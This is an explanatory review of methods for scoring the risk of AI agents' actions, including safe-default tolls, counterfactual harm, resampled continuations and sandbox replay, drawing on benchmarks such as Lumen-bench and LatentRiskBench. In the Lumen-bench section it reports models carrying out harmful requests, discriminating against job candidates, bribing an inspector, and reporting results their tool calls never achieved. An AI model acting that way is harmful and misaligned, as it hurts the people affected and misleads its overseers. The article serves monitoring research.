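CVaR isn't automatically time-consistent, which is a problem when the scorer recalculates it at every step of an episode. Chen (2026) points this out in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper by a researcher in insurance. Under a time-consistent measure, if plan X is certain to look no riskier than plan Y tomorrow, it looks no riskier today. Without this property, a scorer could rate one plan as less risky today even though it is certain to rate the other as less risky tomorrow, whatever happens in between.

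Chen uses the entropic risk measure instead, which is time-consistent:

risk = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γ × loss)]

The exponential gives large losses disproportionate weight, and γ controls how much. With γ at 0.001 per dollar, action A scores $10.20 and action B about $3,140. With γ at 0.0001 per dollar, A scores $10.02 and B about $17. Someone has to choose γ, and for rare disasters that choice can affect the score more than everything the reruns measure.

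### Comparing the action with a safe default

Even a harmless action can have a high R. Suppose the agent writes a line to a log file and then always deletes old_exports without checking first. If the same agent is the continuation policy, writing the log line has an R of 0.2, all of it from the deletion. To find how much risk the action itself added, the scorer needs a baseline to compare it with.

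Chen proposes that an AI agent should pay a toll for each action before taking it, much like an insurance premium. The toll is the difference between two risks:

toll(a) = ρ(loss after a, then π) − ρ(loss after a⁰, then π)

Here ρ is the chosen risk measure, and a⁰ is the safe default, the least committing action that still serves the same intent. In Chen's examples, the default is to save a draft instead of sending an email, draft the payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, and log the proposed change instead of dropping a database table. For old_exports, the default could be to add the folder to a list of proposed deletions. If that carries no risk and ρ is the probability of harm, the toll for the blind deletion is 0.2. The toll for writing the log line, compared with not writing it, is zero, because the blind deletion follows either way.

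Chen requires the contract to fix the safe default in advance. Otherwise the company running the agent could see the toll first and then choose the default that made it smallest. For example, it might declare that the default for deleting old_exports is to delete it with a different command, which would reduce the toll to zero.

The default can also be risky. If the disk is about to fill up and crash a database, leaving old_exports in place is dangerous, and deleting it could have a negative toll. When the toll is negative, Chen sets the charge to zero and gives no credit.

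Chen's toll is well defined only after someone has fixed the safe default, the continuation policy, the risk measure, the set of environment models and the "underwriting boundary", which is the group of actions whose exposure the contract adds together. Chen doesn't claim that the toll is the only correct measure of an action's risk, and accepts other ways of dividing up the total risk, including one based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

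The environment models need the most care. Chen allows a sandbox simulator to supply the losses, but if the simulator restores the exact workspace, the toll for deleting old_exports is zero. So the models have to cover the workspaces that the agent couldn't rule out. The paper is purely mathematical, and Chen rejects the claim that adding tolls always improves the results. For instance, an agent with no safer way to do a task may refuse it.

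### Harm in one realized case

Subtracting the risk without an action from the risk with it can hide which losses the action caused. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a death rate of 20 percent, so Chen's method scores both at 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

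Yet everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway. Of the 20 percent who die after treatment 2, half would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues therefore define harm by comparing outcomes within each case:

harm = E[max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))]

U is how good the outcome is for the person affected, and the expectation averages over the remaining uncertainty about what would have happened under the default. The max keeps cases where the action helped from cancelling cases where it hurt. Benefit is defined the same way in reverse. Averaged over patients, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the improvement in survival. Richens and colleagues prove that this identity holds in general, and they propose giving harm extra weight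 so that an agent won't trade it one for one against benefit.

Chen's toll is interventional, despite having "counterfactual" in its name. It compares what would happen if the agent took the action with what would happen if it took the default, across all cases consistent with h. A counterfactual in the stricter sense is about what would have happened in one case, whose outcome is already settled, if the agent had acted differently. The counterfactual harm of deleting old_exports is 0 if the deletion was lucky, because the user is no worse off than if the agent had left the folder alone, and 1 if it was unlucky. This measure has the same fault as an outcome label when used to judge a decision. But its average over the workspaces that were possible before the deletion is 0.2, the same as the toll, because leaving the folder alone never destroys anything in this example. The toll and this average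 can differ only when the default might also end badly.

A medical trial can't settle which deaths a treatment caused, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, explain that a trial shows the results of each option separately but not what each patient's result would have been under both. If 50 percent of untreated patients and 20 percent of treated patients die, the share of patients killed by the treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. With software, a developer can restore one snapshot twice, delete the folder in one copy, leave it in the other, and see both results for the same hidden contents. Later chance events can still differ between the two runs unless the developer controls them too.

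Sawant and Stensrud's main objection is that pairwise comparisons of harm can be inconsistent. In an invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who starts with no treatment and keeps switching to the less harmful option can therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which are worse for most patients than no treatment. This happens because the rule counts how many patients lose out, not by how much, and because the baseline changes with each comparison. If the scorer compares every action with one fixed default, each action gets a single number and no cycle is possible.

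Another objection is that trying to avoid causing harm can lead to greater losses overall. According to *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by a counterfactual approach will generally lead to more deaths than one chosen by the interventional approach. The same could happen with files. Suppose that copying data off a failing disk rescues 50 files but corrupts two that would have survived. An agent that counts a loss it causes as 30 times as bad as one it fails to prevent would leave the disk alone. Some of the critics also doubt that the counterfactual is ever needed. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that, under assumptions made by defenders of the counterfactual approach, the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful once they use the same information.

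Whichever approach a scorer uses, the answer depends on which action is treated as the default for comparison. The appendices to *Counterfactual harm* discuss Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, she hasn't harmed him, because the default is not giving. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is handing them over, so she has harmed him. Similarly, whether an agent caused harm by letting a backup fail depends on whether looking after backups was part of its mandate, meaning what the user had authorized it to do.

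In another case, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so simply comparing his outcomes with and without Alice's theft shows no harm. Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed, so that preventing her theft doesn't excuse Alice's. A developer faces the same decision when an agent deletes a folder that a nightly clean-up job would have removed. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of wellbeing as the baseline, below which an outcome can count as harm, but acknowledges that choosing the level is complicated.

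### Which workspaces count as similar?

The 20 percent figure is open to the reference-class problem, a standard objection in the philosophy of probability. Suppose that folders with names like old_exports hold the only copy of some data in 5 percent of all workspaces, 40 percent of accountants' workspaces, and 2 percent of workspaces where nobody has opened the folder for a year. The user is an accountant who hasn't opened the folder for a year, and there are no records for that combination. Although all three figures are true, none is obviously the risk for this user's folder.

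Narrowing the class helps only up to a point. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, note that a class of people identical to one individual in every respect would be empty. For the deletion, the narrowest class contains only the actual folder, so the risk is 0 or 1, as in the exact replay. The prefix rules out that class, because the scorer may use only features the agent had observed, but it still leaves many ways to group workspaces.

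Roth and Tolbert concede that data can't settle the right probability for a single case, but they argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. If two scoring models both fit all the records so far but often disagree, we can group the cases where one model's prediction is clearly higher by which model that is. At least one of the two groups must be fairly large, and in that group the models' average predictions are far apart. The true rate can't be close to both averages, so inspecting a sample from the group will prove at least one model wrong.

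Say the first model gives accountants' old folders a 40 percent risk on average and the second gives them 10 percent. Somebody opens 500 of these folders and finds that 60, or 12 percent, contain the only copy of something. The first model's estimate is too high for this group, and correcting it reduces the model's squared error. The developer then looks for the next disagreement. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process ends, and by then the models nearly agree on nearly all cases. Roth and Tolbert give an example in which the models end up within five percentage points of each other on 95 percent of cases. They estimate that this takes at most 34,000 samples, leaving out constant factors.

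This works well for common actions such as deleting folders, provided that somebody actually opens the folders. It works much less well for actions that agents have rarely taken, such as changing the access rules of a hospital's database, because there may not be 500 cases to inspect. Chen is more cautious when pricing a new power for an agent, and uses the highest added risk under any admissible model. If the admissible models put the added risk at 2, 5 and 40 percent, the price is based on 40 percent. This avoids choosing among the models, but somebody still has to decide which ones are admissible, and one absurdly pessimistic model could make every action look dangerous.

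## How do sampled continuations give a risk estimate?

Resampling covers one of the two unknowns in the expected-harm formula, namely what happens after the action. What the workspace contained stays fixed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the recorded trajectory just after the scored action and its result, and discard everything that followed.
2. Restore the environment to its state at that point, with the action's effects in place, and give the agent the same instructions, messages and tool results it had already seen.
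3. Let the continuation policy act until the episode ends, with the model's usual randomness. Do this M times, each time from a fresh copy of the restored state.
4. Apply the harm check, which is the rule or judge that decides whether a run ended in harm, to each of the M endings.
5. Average the results:

estimated risk = (1/M) × Σᵢ harmᵢ

Here harmᵢ is 1 if the i-th continuation ended in harm and 0 if it didn't. To account for severity, a developer can use the size of the loss instead.

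Suppose again that old_exports held the only copy of a file and that the workspace's recycle bin empties when the episode ends. The agent has deleted the folder without looking inside. The developer resets the workspace to its state just after the deletion and samples 20 continuations. In 6 of them, the agent notices its mistake and restores the file from the bin. In the other 14, it carries on with the clean-up and the file is still missing at the end, so the estimated risk is 14/20 = 0.70.

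Twenty runs is a small sample, so the true probability could plausibly be 0.5 or 0.85. The 0.70 estimate applies only if the folder held data with no other copy. If one in five similar-looking workspaces has such a folder, as before, the average risk across all of them is 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14.

The developer should leave the recorded episode out of the average, at least if they picked it because of how it ended. Otherwise, a developer who reruns only episodes that ended in harm would add one harmful outcome to every sample.

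### Why the action stays fixed

If the trajectory is cut one step earlier, before the deletion, the agent decides again in each continuation whether to delete the folder, so the estimate also depends on how often it does. Suppose that in 10 of 20 continuations the agent looks inside first, finds the file and leaves the folder alone. In the other 10 it deletes the folder without looking, and 7 of those runs end with the file missing. The estimate is 7/20 = 0.35, which is the agent's 0.50 rate of deleting multiplied by the 0.70 risk of deleting. If further training made the agent delete the folder in only one run out of ten, the estimate would fall to 0.07, even though each deletion would be as dangerous as before.

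Someone deciding whether to let this agent into the workspace can use the 0.35 estimate. To score the deletion itself, the developer has to hold it fixed and resample only what follows.

Subtracting the risk estimate before a step from the estimate after it shows how much the risk rose at that step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for coding agents, but with the chance of solving the task instead of the chance of harm. They rebuild each stage of a failed run by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, and drop the run if any output or changed file differs from the record. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs made with their main model. The agent then receives only the recorded messages, so it continues as if the run had not been interrupted.

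In one attempt to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations started just before a file search at step 6 succeeded, but none of the 32 started just after it did. The search led the agent to the wrong class, even though it changed no code. Across 47 failed runs, 81 percent of the largest drops in success rate came at steps where the agent was only reading, though such steps also made up 75 percent of all steps.

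Subtracting the risk before an action from the risk after it is a good way to find where a run went wrong, but it can give a dangerous action a score of zero. Suppose an agent misreads a note, takes old_exports for rubbish, and is certain to delete it from then on. The risk is 0.70 both before and after the deletion, so the deletion scores zero and the whole increase in risk is attributed to the misreading. An agent that always deletes folders without checking them would also score zero for each deletion, because the subtraction compares an action with what the same agent usually does. To measure how much risk the deletion added, the developer has to compare it with a safe default instead.

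Asking a model to read the transcript takes much less computation than resampling, but seems to be a poor substitute. When Shen and colleagues had four language models mark the first mistake in each failed run, the agent's estimated chance of success didn't drop at 107 of the 162 steps the models marked. Resampling isn't precise either. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time.

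Continuations can also be sampled from a proposed action before the agent takes it. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for models that control robots in a simulator. At one early decision in an episode, the method compares the robot's intended action with up to two alternatives. It samples four continuations after each action, then executes the action whose continuations most often completed the task safely.

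### The method's history in mathematics

Research on mathematical reasoning had already used the same averaging to help identify which steps of a solution were sound. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) uses it to label steps without human annotators. A model called the completer receives a question and the first few steps of a solution, then writes several different endings. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) explains that each ending is then labeled by comparing its final answer with the correct one. If many endings reach the right answer, the steps so far were probably sound. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on such labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

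*VinePPO* (2024) uses the same average in reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well a half-finished solution will turn out, but these predictions are often inaccurate. VinePPO replaces them with the average result of continuations sampled from that point.

Restoring a state is easy in this setting because the state of a half-written solution is just its text, but an agent's state also includes files, databases and running programs. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, even feeding text back into a model can differ from resuming the original computation, and the average is unbiased only for the sampling procedure that the researcher has declared. The survey adds that the estimate is "not automatically an intervention effect", so it doesn't necessarily show what would have happened if someone had changed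 the step.

### Predicting harm in half-written answers

Kavumba and colleagues use the average to estimate harm instead of correctness. Their filter, StreamGuard, checks a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still writing it. StreamGuard is trained to give an unfinished answer, such as "To build a bomb, first you must", a high score if its likely endings are harmful. A common kind of filter looks for the point at which an answer has already become unsafe, and may pass these words because they give no instructions yet.

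For a prompt x and the beginning y of an answer, the training target is

target(x, y) = (1/M) × Σᵢ judge(x, y + endingᵢ)

The judge is the safety model Qwen3Guard-8B-strict, which gives grades between 0 and 1. The 16 endings come from Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), where B means billions of parameters, all sampled at temperature 0.7 so that they vary. For complete answers, the target is the label in the training data. StreamGuard learns to predict these targets from the text alone, because writing 16 endings at every check would be far too slow for live use. The filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

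The main baseline was Qwen3Guard-Stream, a filter designed to detect the point where an answer turns unsafe. The filters were compared by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With 8 billion parameters each, StreamGuard scored 81.9 on answers and the baseline's strict version scored 80.4. On users' prompts, the scores were 88.2 and 86.7. A separate test used 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the start of the unsafe content. StreamGuard flagged 92.6 percent of them by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9 percent altogether, while the baseline flagged 89.9 percent by that point and missed 7.9 percent. On harmless answers with suspicious wording, the false alarm rates were similar, at 4.5 percent for StreamGuard and 4.6 percent for the baseline. These gains are modest, and a version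 of Qwen3Guard that classifies an answer only once it is complete still scored higher on answers, at 83.6.

The choice of models to write the endings is a choice of continuation policy, and it affected the results:

| Endings written by | Unsafe answers flagged in time | Unsafe answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
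| Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the endings' highest grade as the target instead of their mean. This reduced missed answers to 3.8 percent but raised false alarms to 6.8 percent, and F1 on answers fell to 79.0.

StreamGuard scores text, not tool actions, so there is no environment to restore or damage to inspect, and the only evidence of harm is a safety model's rating of the text. It also scores the prompt and the whole answer so far, so a high score may be due to the user's request rather than the latest sentence. These tests measure whether the filter flags unsafe answers, but they don't establish that a score of 0.3 means 30 percent of the likely endings are harmful, which is what a developer would want from a risk score for actions.

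### A control for resampling itself

Restarting an agent can change the result even if nothing else changes, because the agent gets another try. An experimenter who changes one action, restarts the agent and sees a better ending can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures the effect of restarting alone and subtracts it.

Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online retailer, where a worker agent handles tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. When the worker fails a task, another model reads the whole run, picks one step and proposes a single replacement action. The benchmark restores the state just before that step, after checking that every earlier observation comes out the same byte for byte. It then executes the replacement and lets the same worker finish alone. After five such continuations, it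 runs five more in which the worker's original action takes the place of the replacement. Canale and Soulis call this second set the paired placebo, and define

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Both sets start from the same step, and in both the worker chooses freely only after the fixed action.

Canale and Soulis chose 62 failures that seemed unlikely to be fixed by retrying. The worker had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at each task, and no more than one in five restarts from its first irreversible action had succeeded. Yet when they restarted the runs at random steps, keeping the original action as a placebo, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. A model that picked a random step and repeated the worker's action would therefore seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures if its results weren't compared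 with the placebo. Measured against the placebo, it scored −0.6 percentage points.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models. Its replacements led to success 55.8 percent of the time, and its causal repair was 51.3 points (95 percent interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with a causal repair of 32.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order means little. The control changed some scores noticeably. DeepSeek V4 Pro's replacements led to success slightly more often than Gemini 4 Argon's (53.2 against 52.3 percent), but its causal repair was lower (42.3 against 48.4 points) because the worker recovered more often on its own at the steps DeepSeek had picked.

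In one run, the worker refunded a customer for late deliveries at step 42, then sent him an e-mail at step 43 that failed the final check. Seven models replaced the e-mail, and all five continuations succeeded for each model. Only one of the five placebo runs, which kept the original action, succeeded at that step, so each model scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund amount. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so it scored −60 points. The placebo at step 42 may have succeeded more often because the worker could still rewrite the e-mail, whereas the placebo at step 43 kept the faulty one. With only five runs each, the difference could also be chance.

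Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. A live supervisor sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one, but isn't told how the run will end. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two roles. All these results come from one simulated business, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single small worker model. The results also measure repaired tasks, not prevented harm.

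The same control applies to risk estimates. Suppose the file in old_exports was lost in the recorded episode. It is also lost in 14 of 20 reruns that replay the deletion, but in only 1 of 20 reruns in which the agent lists the folder for approval instead. The safe default therefore lowers the estimated risk from 0.70 to 0.05, a reduction of 0.65. Comparing the default with the recorded episode would give a reduction of 0.95, but 0.30 of that comes from giving the agent another chance to notice its mistake.

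### Should a later repair lower the score?

The estimate of 0.70 counts as harmless the six runs in which the agent restored the file. This is arguably right, because users care about what they end up losing, and a file that comes back after two minutes is hardly a loss. Moving a folder to a recycle bin is also safer than erasing it permanently, and a score that ignored recovery would be the same for both.

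The opposite answer is that the agent did the same thing in all 20 runs and only its later attention differed, so the credit for noticing belongs to the later step. If the careful agent from the earlier example took over after the command, the same command would score only 0.25. Someone might also have needed the file before it was restored.

Counting only the final result can hide damage completely. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) found this with agents that repair a small emulated computer network, in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*. They could calculate the smallest number of commands needed to repair the network from any state, so they knew which commands had made things worse. For one agent, they took 83 commands that had reduced this number and 19 that had increased it, and sampled four continuations from the states before and after each command.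 They scored each command by how much it changed the agent's chance of repairing the network.

All 19 harmful commands scored zero. In 85 of the 102 starting states, none of the four continuations sampled before the command repaired the network, so the agent was probably going to fail anyway and another fault could hardly lower its chances. In 16 others, all four continuations succeeded. Part of the problem was that the harm check looked only at whether the whole network worked at the end. Checking the particular connection that a command had broken would probably have caught more of the damage. Labarta and colleagues preferred to score each command by its immediate effect on the number of repairs needed, which doesn't depend on who acts next. But this requires an exact model of the system, which few real workspaces have.

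For old_exports, a developer can use a fixed script to measure how recoverable the file was, separately from how attentive the agent was. After the deletion, the script tries to restore everything in the recycle bin. It recovers the file in all 20 copies, but would recover nothing after a permanent erasure. A score based on the script therefore rates moving the file to the bin as less risky than erasing it and, as with any fixed continuation policy, doesn't depend on which agent issued the command. But the score would put the risk at zero, even though this agent left the file to disappear in 14 of 20 runs, so it doesn't predict what users will lose.

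## How does rerunning an action in a sandbox show its risk?

Sandbox replay addresses uncertainty about the hidden contents of the workspace, which resampling leaves out. The developer reruns the recorded command in copies of the workspace and examines what it does to each one. The agent's model needs to run again only if the harm depends on what the agent does later.

For a single copy, the procedure has five steps:

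1. Restore the environment to its state just before the action.
2. Replace every outside service with an inert stand-in, which accepts and records requests but has no effect on anything real.
3. Execute the recorded action with its original arguments.
4. Compare the state before and after, including files, database rows and anything the stand-ins recorded.
5. Apply the harm check to the differences.

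Suppose old_exports holds 212 files. After the delete command runs, the comparison lists all 212 as missing. The harm check then searches the rest of the disk for identical copies, finds one for every file, and returns "no harm".

A developer who has no snapshot can sometimes rebuild the state by rerunning every recorded action from the start of the episode. This works for Canale and Soulis because their simulated business is deterministic. Zhao and colleagues compared a fingerprint of each restored container's whole file tree with that of the original.

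The stand-ins need some thought because their replies can decide whether harm occurs. For example, a script might upload files to a backup service and delete the originals only if the upload succeeds. The script will delete the files if the stand-in always reports success, but will look harmless if it always reports failure. Sending an email may not change any file in the workspace, so the harm check has to read the stand-in's outbox.

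### What stored tool calls did when executed

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests, such as deleting evidence or rejecting job candidates for being single mothers. During the test, the tools returned simulated replies. Afterwards, the researchers took the 16,822 responses that contained a call with substantive arguments and, without rerunning any model, executed the stored calls from each response in a fresh copy of a synthetic company. The company had 100 job candidates, 50 employees, 30 patient records and stand-ins for all 21 tools.

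A judge model (OpenAI's o4-mini) had separately labeled each response after reading the request, reply and calls. The table compares these labels with what the calls did.

| Judge's label | Responses | Share that changed the company's state |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the harmful request | 14,499 | 74.2% |
| Objected in words but carried it out | 1,441 | 69.3% |
| Unclear | 197 | 44.7% |
| Used a tool defensively, for example to alert compliance staff | 685 | 97.7% |

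About 26 percent of the responses in the first two rows changed nothing, although the judge considered them harmful. A call can look harmful and still have no effect if its arguments don't fit the system. In one response that the judge labelled unclear, Qwen3-14B tried to filter out trainee candidates from public schools and low-income areas. The model then reported 54 exclusions, a number taken from the simulated reply. The replay excluded nobody, because the candidate records didn't have the fields the model had named.

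In another case, Qwen3-32B reported excluding 20 single mothers, but the replay removed eight. The replay's count depends on how many single mothers the synthetic company happened to contain, so it isn't the "true" number either.

Bonás and colleagues say that a state change is not a harm label, and the last row shows why. Defensive calls changed the state most often, because a report to the compliance department is also a new message in the outbox. Ranked by state change alone, these responses would look the worst. The researchers tried to recognize defensive messages by their recipients, using keywords such as "compliance" and "legal", but the rule classed only 99 of the 669 defensive responses that changed the state as purely defensive.

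The stand-in tools also affected the results. The tool for deleting files recorded a deletion even when the file didn't exist, and the tool for medical records flagged a record as accessed without checking that it was the one requested. Undercounting also seems possible, since the replays recorded no financial transactions at all, although one case study describes a model calling the payment tool to bribe an inspector.

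Every replay in Lumen-bench started from the same company data, so the results show each call's effect in only one company. They are useful for checking a judge's labels, but they can't show the probability of harm across companies that would have looked the same to the model.

### Replay in an audit of a real agent

Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, used replay to confirm the alarms of an automated auditor. Their case study covers four weeks of logs from a marketing agent at an e-commerce company. The auditor is a language model that reads the trajectory up to a proposed action, along with records such as approvals and access rights. It lists the facts that matter under the company's policies, including what a draft contains, where it is going and whether anyone has approved it. The auditor flags the action if it would break a policy given those facts.

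Each flagged action then runs in an inert sandbox set to the reconstructed state. Fixed rules applied to the event log determine whether the action caused a violation, and only confirmed flags count. One typical action was sending a campaign draft to a marketing platform, which is routine for this agent but becomes a violation if the draft now includes internal pricing information and the platform belongs to another company.

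The audit put the agent's residual risk at 0.61, even though the agent looked fairly safe when judged by outcomes, with a violation rate of 0.08. The paper defines both figures as shares of risky workflows, not of everything the agent did. Some of the gap comes from timing rather than luck, because a draft that contains restricted prices does no damage until somebody sends it.

Used this way, replay runs only on flagged actions, so it can remove false alarms but can't find violations that the auditor missed. If the auditor misreads the log, the sandbox starts from that misreading. The auditor may also consult records that the agent never opened. An agent that publishes a price change without checking for approval would then pass if the approval happened to exist, which is another, less obvious form of outcome bias.

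The audit added a median of 430 milliseconds per action, with 5 percent of actions taking longer than 1.9 seconds, and cost an estimated $2.80 per thousand actions. However, Cong and colleagues give the same median and cost for the auditor's model call in a separate comparison of methods, so these figures may leave out the replay.

### Building perturbed copies

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) points out that restoring a snapshot also restores the hidden facts, so replaying an action there repeats the original good or bad luck. This can be useful before an action takes effect. For example, a trial deletion of old_exports in an exact copy can reveal what that particular folder contains. *CASEL* (2026), a method for controlling agents' tool calls, includes a sandbox run among six options for handling a proposed call.

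To judge a decision the agent has already made, the developer has to vary the facts the agent didn't know. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) distinguishes counterfactuals that change the environment from those that change the agent's history. Perturbed copies of the sandbox change only the environment.

The developer begins by listing the facts that the action depended on and the agent had not verified. Most of them are likely to fall under a few headings:

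| Unverified fact | Example of an action | What differs between copies |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | Deleting old_exports | Whether the folder holds a file that exists nowhere else |
| Recipients | Sending a report to a mailing list | Whether the list includes anyone outside the company |
| Permissions | Running a clean-up script | Whether the agent's credentials also work on the live database |
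| Concurrent users | Overwriting a spreadsheet | Whether a colleague has added rows since the agent read it |
| Timing | Deleting yesterday's backup | Whether today's backup has finished |

The developer then changes these facts, again without altering anything the agent had observed. For example, a unique file that replaces a duplicate may need to have the same size as well as the same name.

A developer could adapt Canale and Soulis's byte-for-byte comparison to check that each copy matches what the agent has read. The developer runs the agent's recorded read commands in each copy and discards any copy that gives a different output. The copy can still include changes made after the agent's last read. For example, if a colleague might have added rows to a spreadsheet since the agent read it ten minutes ago, the developer should make the comparison first and add the new rows afterwards.

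The benchmark in *LatentRiskBench* shows that a small change can determine whether a workflow breaks a policy. The two workflows in each of its 100 pairs end with the same action, but only one breaks a policy. In one pair, the agent sends a customer order notification, which goes to the order's verified contact in the harmless version and to someone else in the risky one. An evaluator that saw only the final action caught 9 percent of the violations, while the auditor that also reconstructed the state caught 96 percent.

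These pairs are a good model for perturbed copies in one respect, since the action stays the same while the state changes. But Cong and colleagues change the state by editing the earlier steps of the workflow. In a perturbed copy, those steps must stay the same because they are what the agent knew.

Unverified facts may also be linked. If nobody has opened a folder for a year, a colleague is unlikely to be editing a file in it now. A developer who varies each fact independently will produce some implausible workspaces, and may find harm mostly in those.

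A developer comparing the action with a safe default should start both from the same perturbed copy. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* makes this point about replays in general. The comparison is valid if both runs start from one restored instance, but separately restored copies must be checked to confirm they are identical.

### Where the ranges and weights come from

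A range specifies which values a fact may take, and a weight specifies how often each value should occur. Ranges are easier to obtain. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, have a language model write them. Their framework tests agents in simulated apps for tasks such as payments and customer support. Given a task and a description of the app's data, the model proposes changes of four kinds:

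- to stored data, such as setting an account's status to "limited"
- to messages, such as a false request from the user to cancel
- to tool results, such as a refund that returns an error
- to infrastructure, such as a timeout while the app is fetching card details

The user can edit the list before the framework runs anything. The framework then saves the simulation at important points in the task and, by default, runs eight continuations from each point, with and without a given change.

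The result measures how much each change lowers the chance of completing the task, not how much harm the agent might do. The list of changes doesn't show how often each one occurs, because Agarwal and colleagues are simulating an adversary who wants the agent to fail. Failing in half of the changed copies therefore doesn't imply that the agent would fail in half of ordinary episodes. The unchanged runs also matter because the agent can be likely to fail without any changes. At one point in their tests, its estimated chance of success in those runs was only 0.375.

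The weights have to come from another source, preferably counts of real workspaces. Suppose a developer has 1,000 workspaces with a folder like old_exports, and in 300 of them the folder holds the only copy of some files. The agent ran one command, which showed that nobody had opened the folder for a year. The developer runs the same command in all 1,000 workspaces and gets the same output in 60 of the 300 and 240 of the other 700. Among the workspaces that match what the agent saw, the share where the folder holds an only copy is 60/(60 + 240) = 0.20.

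If the 1,000 workspaces are representative, this gives P(s | h) without any further judgment about weights. When the agent has seen a lot, such as 50 file names, the reference-class problem comes up again, and the developer must either decide which observations are relevant or edit the original snapshot.

Whoever chooses the ranges and weights should not know how the episode ended. Someone who has heard that the folder held last year's accounts will tend to put accounts into far too many copies. This hindsight bias would make the final score look objective when it isn't. Some replay methods already take a similar precaution. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* compares an agent's search decisions with alternatives, and selects each alternative by a rule that uses only the prefix and the list of permitted tools, not the action the agent chose or the reward that followed.

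*ExpGuard* (2026) protects agents from misleading records of past runs. To train its detector, it replays a task with the original record and with a neutralized version. The outcomes of the replays don't influence how the neutralized version is written. A developer could similarly hide the ending of a log by giving only the prefix to a colleague who hasn't seen the rest.

### Fifty exact copies and fifty perturbed ones

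Suppose the developer now scores the deletion of old_exports. Fifty reruns from the exact snapshot give 0 harmful results. Because these runs only repeat one result, the 95 percent Wilson interval for 0 out of 50, a risk of 0 to 7 percent, doesn't apply to any other folder.

The developer then makes 50 perturbed copies, filling the folder in each one by drawing at random from real folders that would have looked the same to the agent. The delete command destroys an only copy in 10 of them:

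estimated risk = 10/50 = 0.20, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 33 percent

If the workspace has a recycle bin, multiplying by the 0.70 chance that the loss lasts lowers this to 0.14, as before. Treating 0.70 as exact gives an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.23, but the real uncertainty is wider because the 0.70 came from only 20 runs.

The 0.20 estimate depends on what the developer put in the folders. The command did damage in 10 of the 50 sandbox copies because the folders in those 10 held the only copy of something. If the developer had chosen exactly 10 folders to hold one, the replay would only have reproduced that choice. The interval around the estimate is meaningful only because the developer drew the contents at random from real folders.

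The replay adds evidence about what the command does in each kind of workspace. In some sandbox copies, the agent's account may lack permission to delete the folder, so the command fails and the only copy of the files survives. If that happened in 3 of the 10, the estimate would fall to 7/50 = 0.14 before any allowance for the recycle bin. In other sandbox copies, the "duplicates" elsewhere on the disk may be links into old_exports, which look like complete files but stop working after the deletion. Someone who only reads the command and a list of files could easily miss either case.

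Some reruns will crash or end with an unclear result. *ExpGuard* gives such replays no label instead of counting them as safe. Suppose 10 of the 50 copies end in harm, 35 don't, and 5 crash. Counting the crashes as harmless gives a risk score of 0.20, leaving them out gives 10/45 = 0.22, and counting them all as harmful gives 0.30. Leaving them out is reasonable if the crashes are unrelated to the action. But a deletion might remove a file that the harm check needs, and then the crashes would be among the most harmful runs.

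### Varying the traffic

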